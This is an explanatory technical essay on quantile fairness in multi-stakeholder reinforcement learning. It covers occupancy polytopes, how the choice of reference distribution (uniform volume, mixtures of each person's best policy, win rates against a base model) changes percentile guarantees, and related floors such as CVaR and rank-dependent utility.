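# Guaranteeing every stakeholder a minimum percentile outcome from a shared AI policy

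## What it means for a policy to sit at a percentile in someone's ranking

Quantile fairness is a standard for choosing how an AI system should behave when it serves several people, or stakeholders, who want different things. The system follows a single policy for all of them, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Each stakeholder would rank the possible policies from worst to best. A policy meets the standard at a level of 40%, for example, when every stakeholder finds it at least as good as 40% of the possible policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) brought the idea from the theory of fair division into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect reward through its actions.

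Percentile rankings are meant to replace the most obvious way of serving many people at once, which is to add up what they want. In that approach, an analyst infers a reward function for each person from their behavior (inverse reinforcement learning), adds the functions together, and computes the policy with the highest total. Suppose a system has only three actions, A, B and C. Ana's inferred reward is 0.9 for A, Ben's is 1 for B, and all their other rewards are 0. The total is highest if the system always does B. Doubling Ana's numbers doesn't change her preferences or how she would act, but A is now worth 1.8, so the highest total comes from always doing A, and Ben gets nothing.

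If Ana always acts optimally, her behavior doesn't reveal the right scale for her numbers, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change her best course of action. Real people make mistakes, and many inference methods try to use those mistakes through a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the long-run reward the action leads to, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Under this model, how often Ana picks each action carries information about scale, but only about the product of β and the reward. If she picks A nearly every time, she may care a great deal about it, or she may just be a careful chooser. An analyst can get a scale for her reward by assuming a value for β, but if that value is wrong, the scale will be wrong too.

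*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the Boltzmann model, a wrong guess for β rescales the inferred reward but leaves the person's ranking of policies intact. It also proves that this is the only error in the model of behavior that is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. The same error can ruin a sum of rewards across people, because it changes the weight of that person's reward in the sum.

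Asking people to compare outputs, as developers of language models do, runs into much the same problem. The usual statistical model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, converts how often people prefer one response to another into a difference in reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many comparisons generated by one set of utilities would recover those utilities up to an added constant, but that real data mix many unlabeled users, who may each supply a single comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that reward, attention and default biases cannot be told apart from comparison frequencies alone, so someone who compares carelessly can look like someone with weak preferences.

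### Policies as points in a polytope

Alamdari and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Stakeholders differ only in their reward functions. Stakeholder i's function, R_i, assigns a number to every pair of a state and an action. The return J_i(π) is stakeholder i's expected long-run reward from policy π. It can be an average per step over an endless run, or a discounted sum in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below 1.

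Returns are awkward when one writes a policy as a list of action probabilities. Suppose a task takes two steps and pays out only if the system goes right both times, which it does with probability p at the first step and r at the second. The expected reward is p × r, a product, and products of this kind pile up as tasks get longer. The way around this is to describe a policy by what it ends up doing. For every state s and action a, let d(s, a) be the long-run share of steps at which the system is in s and takes a. (With discounting, early steps get more weight.) This list of frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure. The return is then

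J_i(π) = Σ d(s, a) · R_i(s, a),

with the sum running over all state-action pairs. In the two-step task, "at the second step, having gone right once, go right again" is one of the pairs, and the awkward product has become a single coordinate. Each pair's reward counts in proportion to how often the pair comes up, and that is all there is to the linearity.

Which lists of frequencies can a policy actually produce? No entry may be negative, and the entries must add up to 1. Beyond that, the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

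Σ_a d(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s′, a′, s) · d(s′, a′) for every state s.

The discounted version adds a term for the starting state. These conditions are all linear, so the lists that satisfy them form a convex body with flat faces, the occupancy polytope O. One can also go back from a point of O to a policy by dividing d(s, a) by the total frequency of state s. (In a state that the system never visits, any action probabilities will do.)

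The midpoint of any two policies in O is also a policy in O, and each stakeholder's return from it is the average of their returns from the original two. The policies that a stakeholder finds exactly as good as π form a flat slice through O, with the policies they like less on one side and the policies they like more on the other.

### The return distribution and the formula for fairness

With a finite list of options, a person's rank for an option is a matter of counting the options below it. One could in principle do that here, restricting attention to deterministic policies, which pick one action in each state. Their number rules this out. In the warehouse-monitoring simulation that Alamdari and colleagues use for their experiments, with 243 states and six actions, there are 6^243 deterministic policies, a number with 190 digits. They measure volume instead. For each stakeholder they define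 a return distribution,

F_i(v) = vol(O ∩ {x : ⟨x, R_i⟩ ≤ v}) / vol(O),

where ⟨x, R_i⟩ is the return that stakeholder i gets from the policy at point x. In words, F_i(v) is the share of the polytope whose policies give i a return of v or less. It is also the probability that a policy picked uniformly at random from O does so. (Volume here means volume in however many dimensions the polytope really has, so for a triangle it is area.) The percentile of π for stakeholder i is F_i(J_i(π)), and π is q-quantile fair if

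vol(O ∩ {x : ⟨x, R_i⟩ ≤ J_i(π)}) ≥ q · vol(O) for every stakeholder i.

A higher q is therefore a stronger guarantee. Under the formula, q = 0.9 means that π is at least as good for i as nine tenths of all policies, which puts it in i's top 10%. Alamdari and colleagues describe the same formula as placing π "among i's top q-fraction of policies", but in ordinary English that would mean the top 90%, which only requires π to be no worse than the bottom tenth. The formula is the version to use because it fits the rest of their paper, where they search for the highest q that they can give everyone.

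Doubling Ana's reward function leaves every policy's percentile in her ranking unchanged. If we replace R_i with aR_i + b, where a is positive, every return J_i becomes aJ_i + b, because the frequencies in an occupancy measure add up to 1. The policies that were no better than π are still no better than π, so they fill the same part of the polytope and π's percentile doesn't change. The same is true of any change to the reward function that keeps the person's ordering of policies, since the percentile depends only on that ordering. Skalse and Abate list all such changes: positive rescaling, bonuses for entering a state that are deducted on leaving it, and shifts of reward between an action's possible next states that keep its expected reward the same.

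Alamdari and colleagues exclude anyone who is indifferent between all policies, since such a person has no meaningful ranking. For everyone else, they observe that the density of returns rises to a single peak and then falls. A small gain in return near the peak therefore moves a policy past many others, while a large gain in the tails may move it past very few.

### Lotteries over three actions

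The system with actions A, B and C has one state, so a policy is a lottery over the three actions. The occupancy polytope is a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at its corners, and percentiles are shares of the triangle's area.

Ana wants only A. If a lottery gives A probability p, she prefers the lotteries that give A a probability higher than p. These form a smaller triangle at the A corner of the triangle of all lotteries. Its sides are 1 − p times as long, so its area is (1 − p)² of the total. The remaining lotteries are no better for her, so a lottery that gives A probability p is at percentile 1 − (1 − p)² in her ranking.

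Dov dislikes only A and does not care how the system splits its time between B and C. The lotteries that are no better for him than this one are those that give A at least p. They form the same small triangle, so his percentile is (1 − p)².

| Probability of A | Percentile for Ana | Percentile for Dov |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.293 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
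| 0.8 | 96% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

The two columns add up to 100% in every row because Ana and Dov want exactly opposite things. At p = 0.5, both have a normalized return of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best. Yet Ana is at her 75th percentile and Dov at his 25th. This is due to the shape of the triangle. Most lotteries put less than half their weight on A, so most are worse for Ana than this one and better for Dov. Ana's percentile also rises more slowly as p increases. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 lifts her by 19 percentage points, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lifts her by one.

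Suppose Eva values A at 1, C at 0 and B at m, somewhere in between. The lotteries she values exactly as much as "always B" lie on a straight line from the B corner of the triangle to the point a fraction m of the way from C to A. The lotteries she considers worse are on C's side of that line and fill a fraction m of the triangle's area, so "always B" is at her percentile m. If she values B at 0.9, for example, "always B" is at 90%.

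### Percentiles of policies, outcomes and people

"Percentile" can refer to other distributions in this setting, and a promise about one of them is no promise about another.

F_i compares whole policies, but we can also take percentiles of the outcomes a single policy might produce. Suppose the system draws once from a lottery with half its weight on A and half on B, then keeps the result. The policy is at Ana's 75th percentile, but it has a 50% chance of giving her nothing she wants, so the tenth percentile of her outcomes is her worst possible outcome. Risk measures such as conditional value at risk, the average over the worst given fraction of a distribution, more often describe this spread of outcomes.

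One can also rank people by how well they do and look at the person a tenth of the way from the bottom. Guaranteeing that person a minimum outcome leaves everyone below them unprotected, whereas a q-quantile fair policy must reach at least the q-quantile in every stakeholder's own ranking of policies.

A percentile is easiest to confuse with a share of people in "80%-approvals", a voting rule that Alamdari and colleagues test alongside quantile fairness. A stakeholder approves a policy if it reaches at least the 80th percentile of that stakeholder's own ranking, and the rule picks a policy with the most approvals, however many that is. With Ana, Ben and Dov, no policy gets more than two approvals. "Always B" gets two, from Ben and Dov, even though it is the worst possible outcome for Ana.

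### Strength of preference, between people and within one person

Percentiles don't require a common scale of welfare, so nobody has to decide whether one unit of Ana's reward equals one of Ben's. Alamdari and colleagues note that economists and moral philosophers have long distrusted such comparisons. A lottery with half its weight on A and half on B puts Ana and Ben each at the 75th percentile whether Ana's reward for A is 0.9, 1.8 or 1,000.

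Percentiles don't measure how much an outcome matters to someone. If A is a treatment Ana needs to stay alive and B is a color scheme Ben finds pleasant, their percentiles are the same as if both were choosing colors. A rule that looks only at percentiles will compromise between them, which can greatly reduce total welfare. Treating equal percentiles as equal treatment is a moral position, because it gives each person the same standing in their own ranking without considering how well off they are.

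Percentiles do reflect the strength of preferences within one person. Where "always B" lands in Eva's ranking depends on how much she values B relative to A and C. Her ranking covers lotteries and whole courses of action, and we can't rank those without knowing how much of one thing she would give up for another. Estimating a percentile therefore takes more information than the word "ranking" suggests. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method using only judgments of which response is better can always find the model a person likes best. In their example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error, a gain of 100, and another improves the wording on two other prompts, a gain of 0.2 each. Counting wins favors the second model two to one, and a percentile computed from wins would be wrong in the same way.

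Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people what they would pay for an improvement, and they collected more than 25,000 such judgments. A reward model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with a squared error about 56% lower than one trained on plain comparisons. The researchers want to capture the preferences of a single party, the model's developer, rather than use money to put different people on a common scale. They suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's own standard deviation, which removes most of the difference between a person who feels strongly about everything and a person who does not, but keeps the within-person information that a percentile needs.

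A person's behavior also doesn't determine a policy's percentile in their ranking. Someone who always chooses A may be like Ana, for whom "always B" is at percentile 0, or like Eva if she valued B at 0.9, for whom it would be at percentile 90. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a trivial case with one state and two actions, optimal behavior alone does not in general determine how a person ranks policies. Behavior with Boltzmann-style mistakes does, but only if people really make mistakes in that pattern, and only for the environment where the analyst observed them. A reward function learned there can rank policies very inaccurately if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the inference is accurate. That is reasonable for a paper about aggregation, but their percentiles are exact only relative to rewards that others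 must infer correctly.

### Older versions of the idea

Bargaining theory had rules of this kind long before they were applied to AI. *Fallback Bargaining*, by Brams and Kilgour, describes a procedure in which bargainers rank all the alternatives and first insist on their top choices. If these differ, everyone adds their second choice, then their third, until some alternative is on every list. Two people who rank five options in exactly opposite orders agree on the middle one in the third round. The procedure finds the option whose lowest rank across the bargainers is as high as possible. Others arrived at the same solution under different names, including "unanimity compromise" and "Rawlsian arbitration rule", which de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) collect. The max-quantile rule uses volume instead of rank, and picks a policy whose lowest percentile across stakeholders is as high as possible.

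For a continuous set of outcomes, the closest precedent is the equal-area solution. In *The area monotonic solution to the cooperative bargaining problem*, Anbarci and Bigelow (1994) consider the set of utility pairs that two bargainers could reach. They draw a line from the point the bargainers get if talks fail, dividing the set into two equal areas, and the solution is where that line meets the efficient frontier. If the solution is (x, y), with utilities measured from the point of failure, the half below the line contains a right triangle of area xy/2 and every outcome that gives the first bargainer more than x. The half above contains another triangle of area xy/2 and every outcome that gives the second bargainer more than y. Since the halves and the triangles are equal in area, the outcomes that one bargainer would prefer to the solution fill the same area as those the other would prefer.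 Both bargainers are therefore at the same percentile, counted over utility pairs instead of policies, and rescaling either person's utility doesn't affect this result.

Anbarci (1993), in *Noncooperative Foundations of the Area Monotonic Solution*, analyzes a game in which two players take turns proposing an alternative from a finite list, and the other either accepts it or removes it for good. If the alternatives are spread uniformly over the bargaining set, the result of rational play also converges to the equal-area outcome as the list grows. Anbarci (2006), in *Finite Alternating-Move Arbitration Schemes and the Equal Area Solution*, finds the same limit for several other alternating-move schemes.

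The immediate source for Alamdari and colleagues is *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023), which is about dividing goods that can't be split. Suppose each item is given to a person picked at random. A bundle is q-quantile fair to someone if, with probability at least q, it is at least as good for them as what they would get that way. This too can be interpreted in terms of vetoes, where everyone submits an equally long list of allocations they refuse to accept, and the question is how long the lists can be if at least one allocation must always remain. In the triangle, at q = 0.5, Ana would veto every lottery that gives A less than 0.293.

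Ties matter much more with indivisible goods than in a polytope. If two people want a single item, the one who goes without is still at the 50th percentile, since half of all random allocations would also have left that person with nothing. In the occupancy polytope, the policies that tie with a given one form a slice with no volume, so this problem disappears. The guarantees are also stronger. Babichenko and colleagues reach a floor of 1/(2e), about 18%, only by assuming an unproved conjecture in combinatorics, while Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone at least 1/e, about 37%. *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* has since used the same definition and presents an algorithm that meets it using ordinary policy optimization.

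## Choosing the set of policies to count over

A percentile is defined only relative to some collection. In quantile fairness, that collection is a reference distribution, a probability distribution over the policies against which a person's outcome is ranked. Alamdari and colleagues use the uniform distribution over the occupancy polytope, but there are other options, and switching to one can change what a person gets by more than raising q from 50% to 99% does.

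Fair division had an obvious candidate in the random bundle that Babichenko and colleagues use, because beating it means doing better than an equal chance at every item. The polytope has no such built-in meaning. Its shape depends on which actions the system has and how the environment responds to them, and does not change with the number of stakeholders.

### Uniform over the occupancy polytope

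Because of this independence, engineers can fix the reference before anyone states a preference, and no stakeholder can shift it by exaggerating. But actions that nobody wants then count as much as the ones people are arguing about.

Suppose the system with actions A, B and C acquires more actions, all worthless to Ana, who still wants only A. With L actions in total, the lotteries that give A a probability above p form a copy of the whole set, shrunk by a factor of 1 − p in each of its L − 1 dimensions. Ana's percentile is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(L−1), and to bring her up to percentile q the system must choose A with probability

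p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/(L−1)).

| Number of actions | Probability of A at Ana's median | At her 90th percentile | At her 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.3% | 68.4% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 6.7% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| 101 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

A random lottery over 101 actions gives each action a probability of about 1% on average, so most of these lotteries are easy to beat. Ana is far better off with a guarantee of the median outcome among lotteries over three actions than with a guarantee of the 99th-percentile outcome among lotteries over 101.

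Adding actions affects a compromise differently depending on who else is involved. An even split between A and B puts Ana and Ben at their 75th percentiles when there are three actions and at their 99.9th when there are eleven. The max-quantile rule picks the even split in both cases, so only the percentiles change. With Ana and Dov, who dislikes A and is equally happy with everything else, the outcome changes too. The rule equalizes their percentiles by giving A a probability of 29.3% with three actions and 0.7% with 101, so adding 98 actions that neither of them would miss settles the dispute almost entirely in Dov's favor.

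What counts as a uniform distribution over policies also depends on how we describe a policy. In the two-step task, where the system goes right with probability p at the first step and r at the second, suppose a wrong first step ends the attempt. If we draw p and r independently and uniformly, a policy that succeeds 25% of the time is at about the 60th percentile. If we draw uniformly from the occupancy polytope, where the coordinates are p and p × r, the same policy is at the 44th. Policies that rarely reach the second step take up little volume in the polytope, since what they would do there hardly matters. This is a sensible property for a reference, but here it moves the policy from above the median to below it.

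### What happens in large environments

Suppose a system has two actions in each of 300 states and visits the states equally often, whatever it does. Hana wants it to take the same action in every state. Under the uniform reference, the probability that it takes her action in each state is an independent draw between 0 and 1, and her normalized return is the average of the 300 draws. Each draw has a variance of 1/12, so the average has a standard deviation of √(1/(12 × 300)), or 1/60. Her 1st percentile is a normalized return of about 0.46, and her 99th is about 0.54.

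Switching from a policy in Hana's bottom 1% to one in her top 1% raises her return by only 8% of its possible range. A policy that follows her wishes 60% of the time is six standard deviations above the average, and only about one random policy in a billion is better. Above that level, percentiles barely distinguish a policy that is a modest improvement for her from one that gives her everything she wants.

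Ivo cares about only one of the 300 states. His normalized return is a single uniform draw, so his 99th percentile is 0.99. Guaranteeing the 99th percentile gives Ivo nearly everything he could have, while Hana gets little more than she would if the system tossed a coin in every state. In this environment, the same percentile is worth far more to people who care about few states.

In other environments, most random policies score near the bottom of the scale. If the two-step task is extended to k steps, all of which must succeed, the coordinates of the polytope are the probabilities of still being on track after each step. The share of the polytope's volume where the final probability is at least v is (1 − v)^k. With 20 steps, policies that succeed at least half the time fill less than a millionth of the volume, and the median policy succeeds 3.4% of the time.

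*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* proves that in some environments, the policies with non-trivial reward fill an exponentially small part of the polytope, so a quantile floor is useful only if q is exponentially close to 1. Finding the right q by sampling random policies then takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of states. The theorem concerns specially constructed environments, but the warehouse simulation shows signs of the same problem, since its highest common floor is 99.9% when counted over the polytope.

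### Mixtures of each person's best policy

The remedy in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* is to count over a much smaller set, called K*. For each stakeholder i, find a policy π*_i that is best for that person, and write down what it gives everyone. This is a list of n returns,

Φ(π) = (J_1(π), …, J_n(π)).

K* consists of all the lists of returns that one can reach by mixing these n policies:

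K* = conv{Φ(π*_1), …, Φ(π*_n)}.

Here "conv" means the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages. The reference distribution is uniform over K*, so the chosen policy is always compared with a compromise among policies that people want. K* has at most n − 1 dimensions, regardless of the number of states and actions.

For Ana and Ben, K* is a line segment from "everything for Ana" to "everything for Ben", and an even split between A and B is at the 50th percentile for both people. The same is true of Ana and Dov, so the max-quantile rule now gives A a probability of 50% instead of 29.3%. Useless actions change neither result because K* contains only returns.

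The median floor now depends on the number of people instead of the number of actions. If 101 people each want a different action, the floor is again 0.7% for each person. That figure is easier to defend here, since 101 people with nothing in common can't all get more than 1% of the system's time.

K* also has a guarantee that the polytope lacks. If no policy gives anyone a negative return, following each person's best policy 1/n of the time gives everyone at least 1/n of their maximum return. When the n corners of K* are distinct and none lies within the span of the others, this mixture is the center of K*. The paper proves that K* always contains a policy that gives everyone both 1/n of their maximum return and a percentile of at least 1/e. By comparison, the policy at the center of the polytope in the 20-step task succeeds only once in 21 attempts.

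Unlike a percentile guarantee, the 1/n guarantee depends on where zero falls on each person's return scale. If Ana's worst policy gives her 10 and her best gives her 11, every policy gives her more than a third of her maximum. Measuring each person's returns relative to their worst policy avoids this problem.

K* has its own drawback: each person's favorite policy can change everyone else's percentiles. Suppose Eva values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while Finn values B at 1, A at 0.9 and C at 0. With only these two stakeholders, K* contains the mixtures of A and B, and "always B" is at Eva's 0th percentile because it is the worst of them for her. If Cleo joins and wants only C, K* becomes the full triangle of mixtures of A, B and C. "Always B" then rises to Eva's 90th percentile, although it gives her the same return as before, and her median floor falls from a return of 0.95 to 0.67.

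The definition also gives odd results when two people have nearly the same preferences. If Ana has an exact twin, K* is still a line segment, and the max-quantile rule still divides the time evenly between A and B. But if the twin's favorite is A′, a slight variation on A that Ana likes almost as much, K* becomes a thin triangle with two corners close together at Ana's end and most of its area near them. Ben's median floor drops from getting B 50% of the time to getting it 29% of the time, and the max-quantile rule also gives him B 29% of the time.

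Arguably, two people deserve more weight than one, but K* gives a twin the full extra weight only if A and A′ differ, however slightly. Inferred rewards are noisy, so two people's estimated rewards will almost never match exactly. Whether Ana's twin counts may therefore depend on estimation error.

### Win rates against an existing model

Counting by volume does not work for language models because almost all possible strings of text are gibberish. Nearly any working chatbot would beat a policy that spreads its probability over all those strings. Developers instead count over an existing model's answers.

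Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace the reward for an answer y to a prompt x with its percentile among a reference model's answers to the same prompt:

R_q(x, y) = Pr[R(x, y′) ≤ R(x, y)], where y′ is a random answer from the reference model.

Their reason is computational. Training toward a known optimal policy normally requires a constant that is very hard to estimate. Using percentiles gives an exact formula for this constant when ties are rare, because the percentiles of the reference model's own answers are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the original reward. On LeetCode programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model passed 32.7% of test cases on average after this training, compared with 30.2% after direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs of answers.

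Matrenok and colleagues estimate each percentile from one to 20 reference answers. With a single reference answer, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. One reference answer was enough for their best chat models on one dataset, where the training answers came from a stronger model and mostly scored far above the reference. Such a rough estimate can help train a model, but would be of little use for checking whether a particular person had reached a promised percentile.

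*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's average percentile over all its answers is its win rate, the share of comparisons with the reference model that it wins. A tie counts as half a win, so any model has a win rate of 50% against itself. The reference in that paper is a fixed base model, such as one with supervised fine-tuning but no training on preferences. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) also starts from the base model, then extends its results to other comparators, such as the strong model used in AlpacaEval-style benchmarks. The win rate depends heavily on the comparator. The Llama model that Matrenok and colleagues started from won 10.8% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but would win 50% against itself.

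To turn a win rate into a floor, one could require the model's answers to win at least a share q of comparisons in every stakeholder's judgment. A floor of 50% is then always possible, because the reference model itself meets it. For someone who wants only one kind of answer, the win rate is

½ + ½(a − a_ref),

where a is how often the new model gives that kind of answer and a_ref is how often the reference model does. Suppose the reference model chooses A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. To reach 50%, Ana needs A 98% of the time, while Ben needs B only 1% of the time. Both have the same percentile because each is being compared with what they already had. A floor of this kind protects people against losing ground, and carries over whatever inequality the reference model started with.

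A win rate also differs from a policy's percentile because it ranks each answer separately and then averages the ranks, whereas the percentile is found by averaging a person's rewards into a return and then ranking that return among those of other policies. Suppose the reference model always gives answers worth 10, and a new model gives an answer worth 11 nine times in ten and one worth −1,000 the tenth time. The new model has a win rate of 90%, but its average return is about −90, so any ranking of policies by return would put it below the reference.

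Sriraman and Block nonetheless defend win rates. They argue that when people only compare answers, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering, and that a measure of success shouldn't change when someone rescales the reward model. They also prove that a reward model can predict nearly all comparisons correctly without ensuring a high expected reward. This gap is serious if a few answers are catastrophic, as with the dangerous medical error in Whitfill and Slocum's example.

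The order of operations has the opposite effect on Hana. A policy that follows her wishes 60% of the time is better than nearly all random policies, but it would win only 55% of comparisons with a model that picks one of the two actions at random in each state. Random policies have similar average scores over hundreds of states. Win rates avoid this concentration problem because they compare single answers, which still vary.

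### Duplicated options

Reference sets made from data can also contain many copies of the same thing. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a near-copy of an option can substantially shift the reward function that the standard method learns from comparisons, even when the copy is arbitrarily close to the original. That method ranks options by their average win rate against all the options in the dataset, which is in effect a percentile counted over the dataset, so an added copy changes what the other options are compared against.

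They illustrate this with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotators, who placed different weights on food, art and romance. The reward function trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, the resulting reward function scored descriptions about art highest.

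Their solution is to weight each option by the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other. In their illustration, three options sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it brings the pair's combined weight to 0.42, whereas counting every option equally would raise that corner's share from a third to a half. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic roughly the same score with and without the copies.

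The method still depends on a choice of reference, because someone must choose how to measure distance between options and where to set the boundary of the space, though this choice may be easier to defend than the one it replaces. Procaccia and colleagues tried several boundaries in the Paris experiment and found similar results. They did not estimate how common harmful duplication is in real datasets.

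Uniform volume in the polytope has the same weakness. Suppose a designer lists A twice, as A1 and A2, alongside B and C. The share of lotteries that give A1 and A2 a combined probability of at most p is 3p² − 2p³, so Ana's median floor rises from 29% to 50%. Applied to Ana and Ben, the max-quantile rule moves from an even split between A and B to about 65% for A and 35% for B. Listing C twice instead would lower Ana's median floor to 21%. Exact copies of actions don't change K*, since they lead to the same returns.

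Duplication would also matter if developers ranked a language model among other complete models, since the percentile would again apply to whole policies. Ten slightly modified versions of one chatbot would count as ten separate policies.

### Who chooses the reference

The developer usually chooses the set by defining the system's actions, training the base model and picking the comparator. A developer can compare the system with worse policies, which raises every stakeholder's percentile without changing the system. A developer who wants to favor one stakeholder can list that stakeholder's preferred action twice, or start from a model that already neglects the others. Procaccia and colleagues mention both deliberate manipulation and accidental duplication as reasons to protect against copies.

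K* gives stakeholders some of this power. Suppose there is a fourth action, D, that Ben likes exactly as much as B and that Ana values at −1, compared with 1 for A and 0 for B. If Ben names "always B" as his best policy, Ana and Ben end up with an even split. If he names "always D", Ana's returns in K* run from −1 to 1, so an even split between A and B puts her at the 75th percentile and Ben at the 50th. The max-quantile rule then reduces A to one third and raises B to two thirds, which puts both of them at the 67th percentile. The system never takes action D, so Ben gains only because naming it raises Ana's percentile for any given mix of A and B. He can name it without lying because he likes D as much as B.

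Breaking ties in favor of the policy that is best for other people would prevent this, but Ben could get around that rule by claiming to like D slightly more than B. With the uniform reference over the polytope, he wouldn't benefit from such a claim in the same way, because his stated preferences don't affect how Ana's percentiles are counted.

Fixing the reference set before anyone has computed its consequences would make it harder to choose a set for the outcome it produces. Publishing what each floor guarantees in concrete terms would also help. "The 99.9th percentile among eleven actions" and "A half the time" describe the same policy for Ana, but she can see what she will get only from the second. Normalized returns are a less reliable substitute, since adding one disastrous action lowers the bottom of the scale and makes every other policy look better.

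## Percentiles, CVaR and rank-dependent utility as ways to set the floor

A reference distribution over policies gives each stakeholder a distribution of returns. To guarantee a minimum outcome, a developer must reduce those returns to one number, the lowest return the chosen policy may give that person. Quantile fairness uses the return at a single rank. At q = 50%, the floor is the return of the policy in the middle of the person's ranking, however good or bad the policies on either side are. A developer could instead use the average return over all the reference policies, or over only the worst of them.

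Economists face the same choice when they value a gamble. Suppose the system drew one policy at random from the reference distribution and followed it from then on. A person's certainty equivalent for this gamble is the smallest certain return they would accept instead, and theories of choice under risk differ in how they calculate it. If each person's floor is set at that level, everyone gets a policy they consider at least as good as the random draw.

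### One formula for many floors

Let F_i^{-1}(u) be the return at rank u in stakeholder i's ranking, so that F_i^{-1}(0.5) is the median return. A general floor is a weighted average of these quantiles,

floor_i = ∫₀¹ w(u) · F_i^{-1}(u) du,

where no weight is negative and the weights average 1. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, studies this family under the name "spectral aggregation", and allows any probability distribution over ranks, so a single rank can carry all the weight.

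Putting all the weight on rank q gives the percentile floor. Equal weights, with w(u) = 1 everywhere, give the mean. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α puts a weight of 1/α on every rank below α and none on the ranks above, so it is the average return over the worst fraction α of the reference policies. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst return as α shrinks toward 0.

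The mean has a counterpart in fair division. As Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026), in *Thinned Quantile Shares Are Universally Feasible*, point out, replacing the quantile in a quantile share with an expected value gives the proportional share, which is 1/n of what a person thinks all the goods are worth. (This holds when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items.)

The floors differ for Dov, who dislikes A and is equally happy with B and C. If A is worth 0 to him and B and C are worth 1, a lottery that gives A probability p has a return of 1 − p. A return of v is at percentile v² in his ranking, so the return at rank u is √u. His median is √0.5, or 0.707. His mean is ∫₀¹ √u du, or 0.667, and the average over his worst half is 2 ∫₀^0.5 √u du, or 0.471. For Ana, who wants only A, the return at rank u is 1 − √(1 − u).

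| Floor | Dov's return | Dov's percentile | Ana's return | Ana's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.707 | 50% | 0.293 | 50% |
| Mean | 0.667 | 44% | 0.333 | 56% |
| Average of worst half | 0.471 | 22% | 0.138 | 26% |
| Average of worst tenth | 0.211 | 4% | 0.025 | 5% |

Most lotteries suit Dov fairly well and a few suit him very badly, which pulls his mean below his median. Ana's returns are skewed the other way, so her mean is above her median. A mean floor therefore gives them different percentiles, and someone who thinks fairness means equal standing in one's own ranking will object to that. The name "worst half" can also mislead. In the table, a floor at the worst-half average is much weaker than one at the median, because that average includes only returns at or below the median.

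### What each theory allows a rational person to do

In expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each outcome and averages the utilities, weighted by probability. Under the theory's central axiom, independence, someone who prefers gamble X to gamble Y must also prefer a coin toss between X and any third gamble Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. If utility equals the return, a gamble's certainty equivalent is its mean return. Caution has to come from a curved utility function, in which each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before.

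Rank-dependent utility allows caution to come from the weights as well. With outcomes x_1 to x_n ordered from worst to best and having probabilities p_1 to p_n, the value of a gamble is

V = Σ_i [f(p_1 + … + p_i) − f(p_1 + … + p_{i−1})] · U(x_i),

where f rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. If U(x) = x, this is the weighted average of quantiles again, with f(u) as the total weight on ranks up to u.

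Quiggin (2022), in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, describes arriving at this formula while trying to correct a 1977 model by Handa, which weighted each outcome's probability separately and so could favor a gamble that was worse in every possible case. Suppose a 10% probability gets a weight of 15%. Ten outcomes between 0.98 and 0.99, each with a probability of 10%, are then worth about 1.48 together, more than a certain outcome of 1. Rank-based weights always add up to 1, so splitting an outcome into several similar ones can't inflate its value.

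Quiggin's original example of why rank should matter is a worker whose income is spread evenly between $20,000.01 and $21,000, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. The job is as likely as any particular income in the normal range, but it seems reasonable for the worker to weight it differently.

The original axioms require a complete ordering of gambles, respect for dominance, continuity and a restricted form of independence that covers only 50–50 mixtures. This independence axiom applies to two gambles with the same probabilities. At each rank, there is a sure outcome that the person considers as good as a coin toss between the two gambles' outcomes at that rank. A gamble over these sure outcomes, with the same probabilities, must be as good as a coin toss between the certainty equivalents of the original gambles.

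These axioms force f(½) to equal ½, so the worse half of the outcomes has the same total weight as the better half. This would exclude CVaR at every level below 1, but later versions of the theory drop the restriction. Quiggin also acknowledges that the 1982 derivation was wrong. *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) showed that a minor change to the axioms repairs it.

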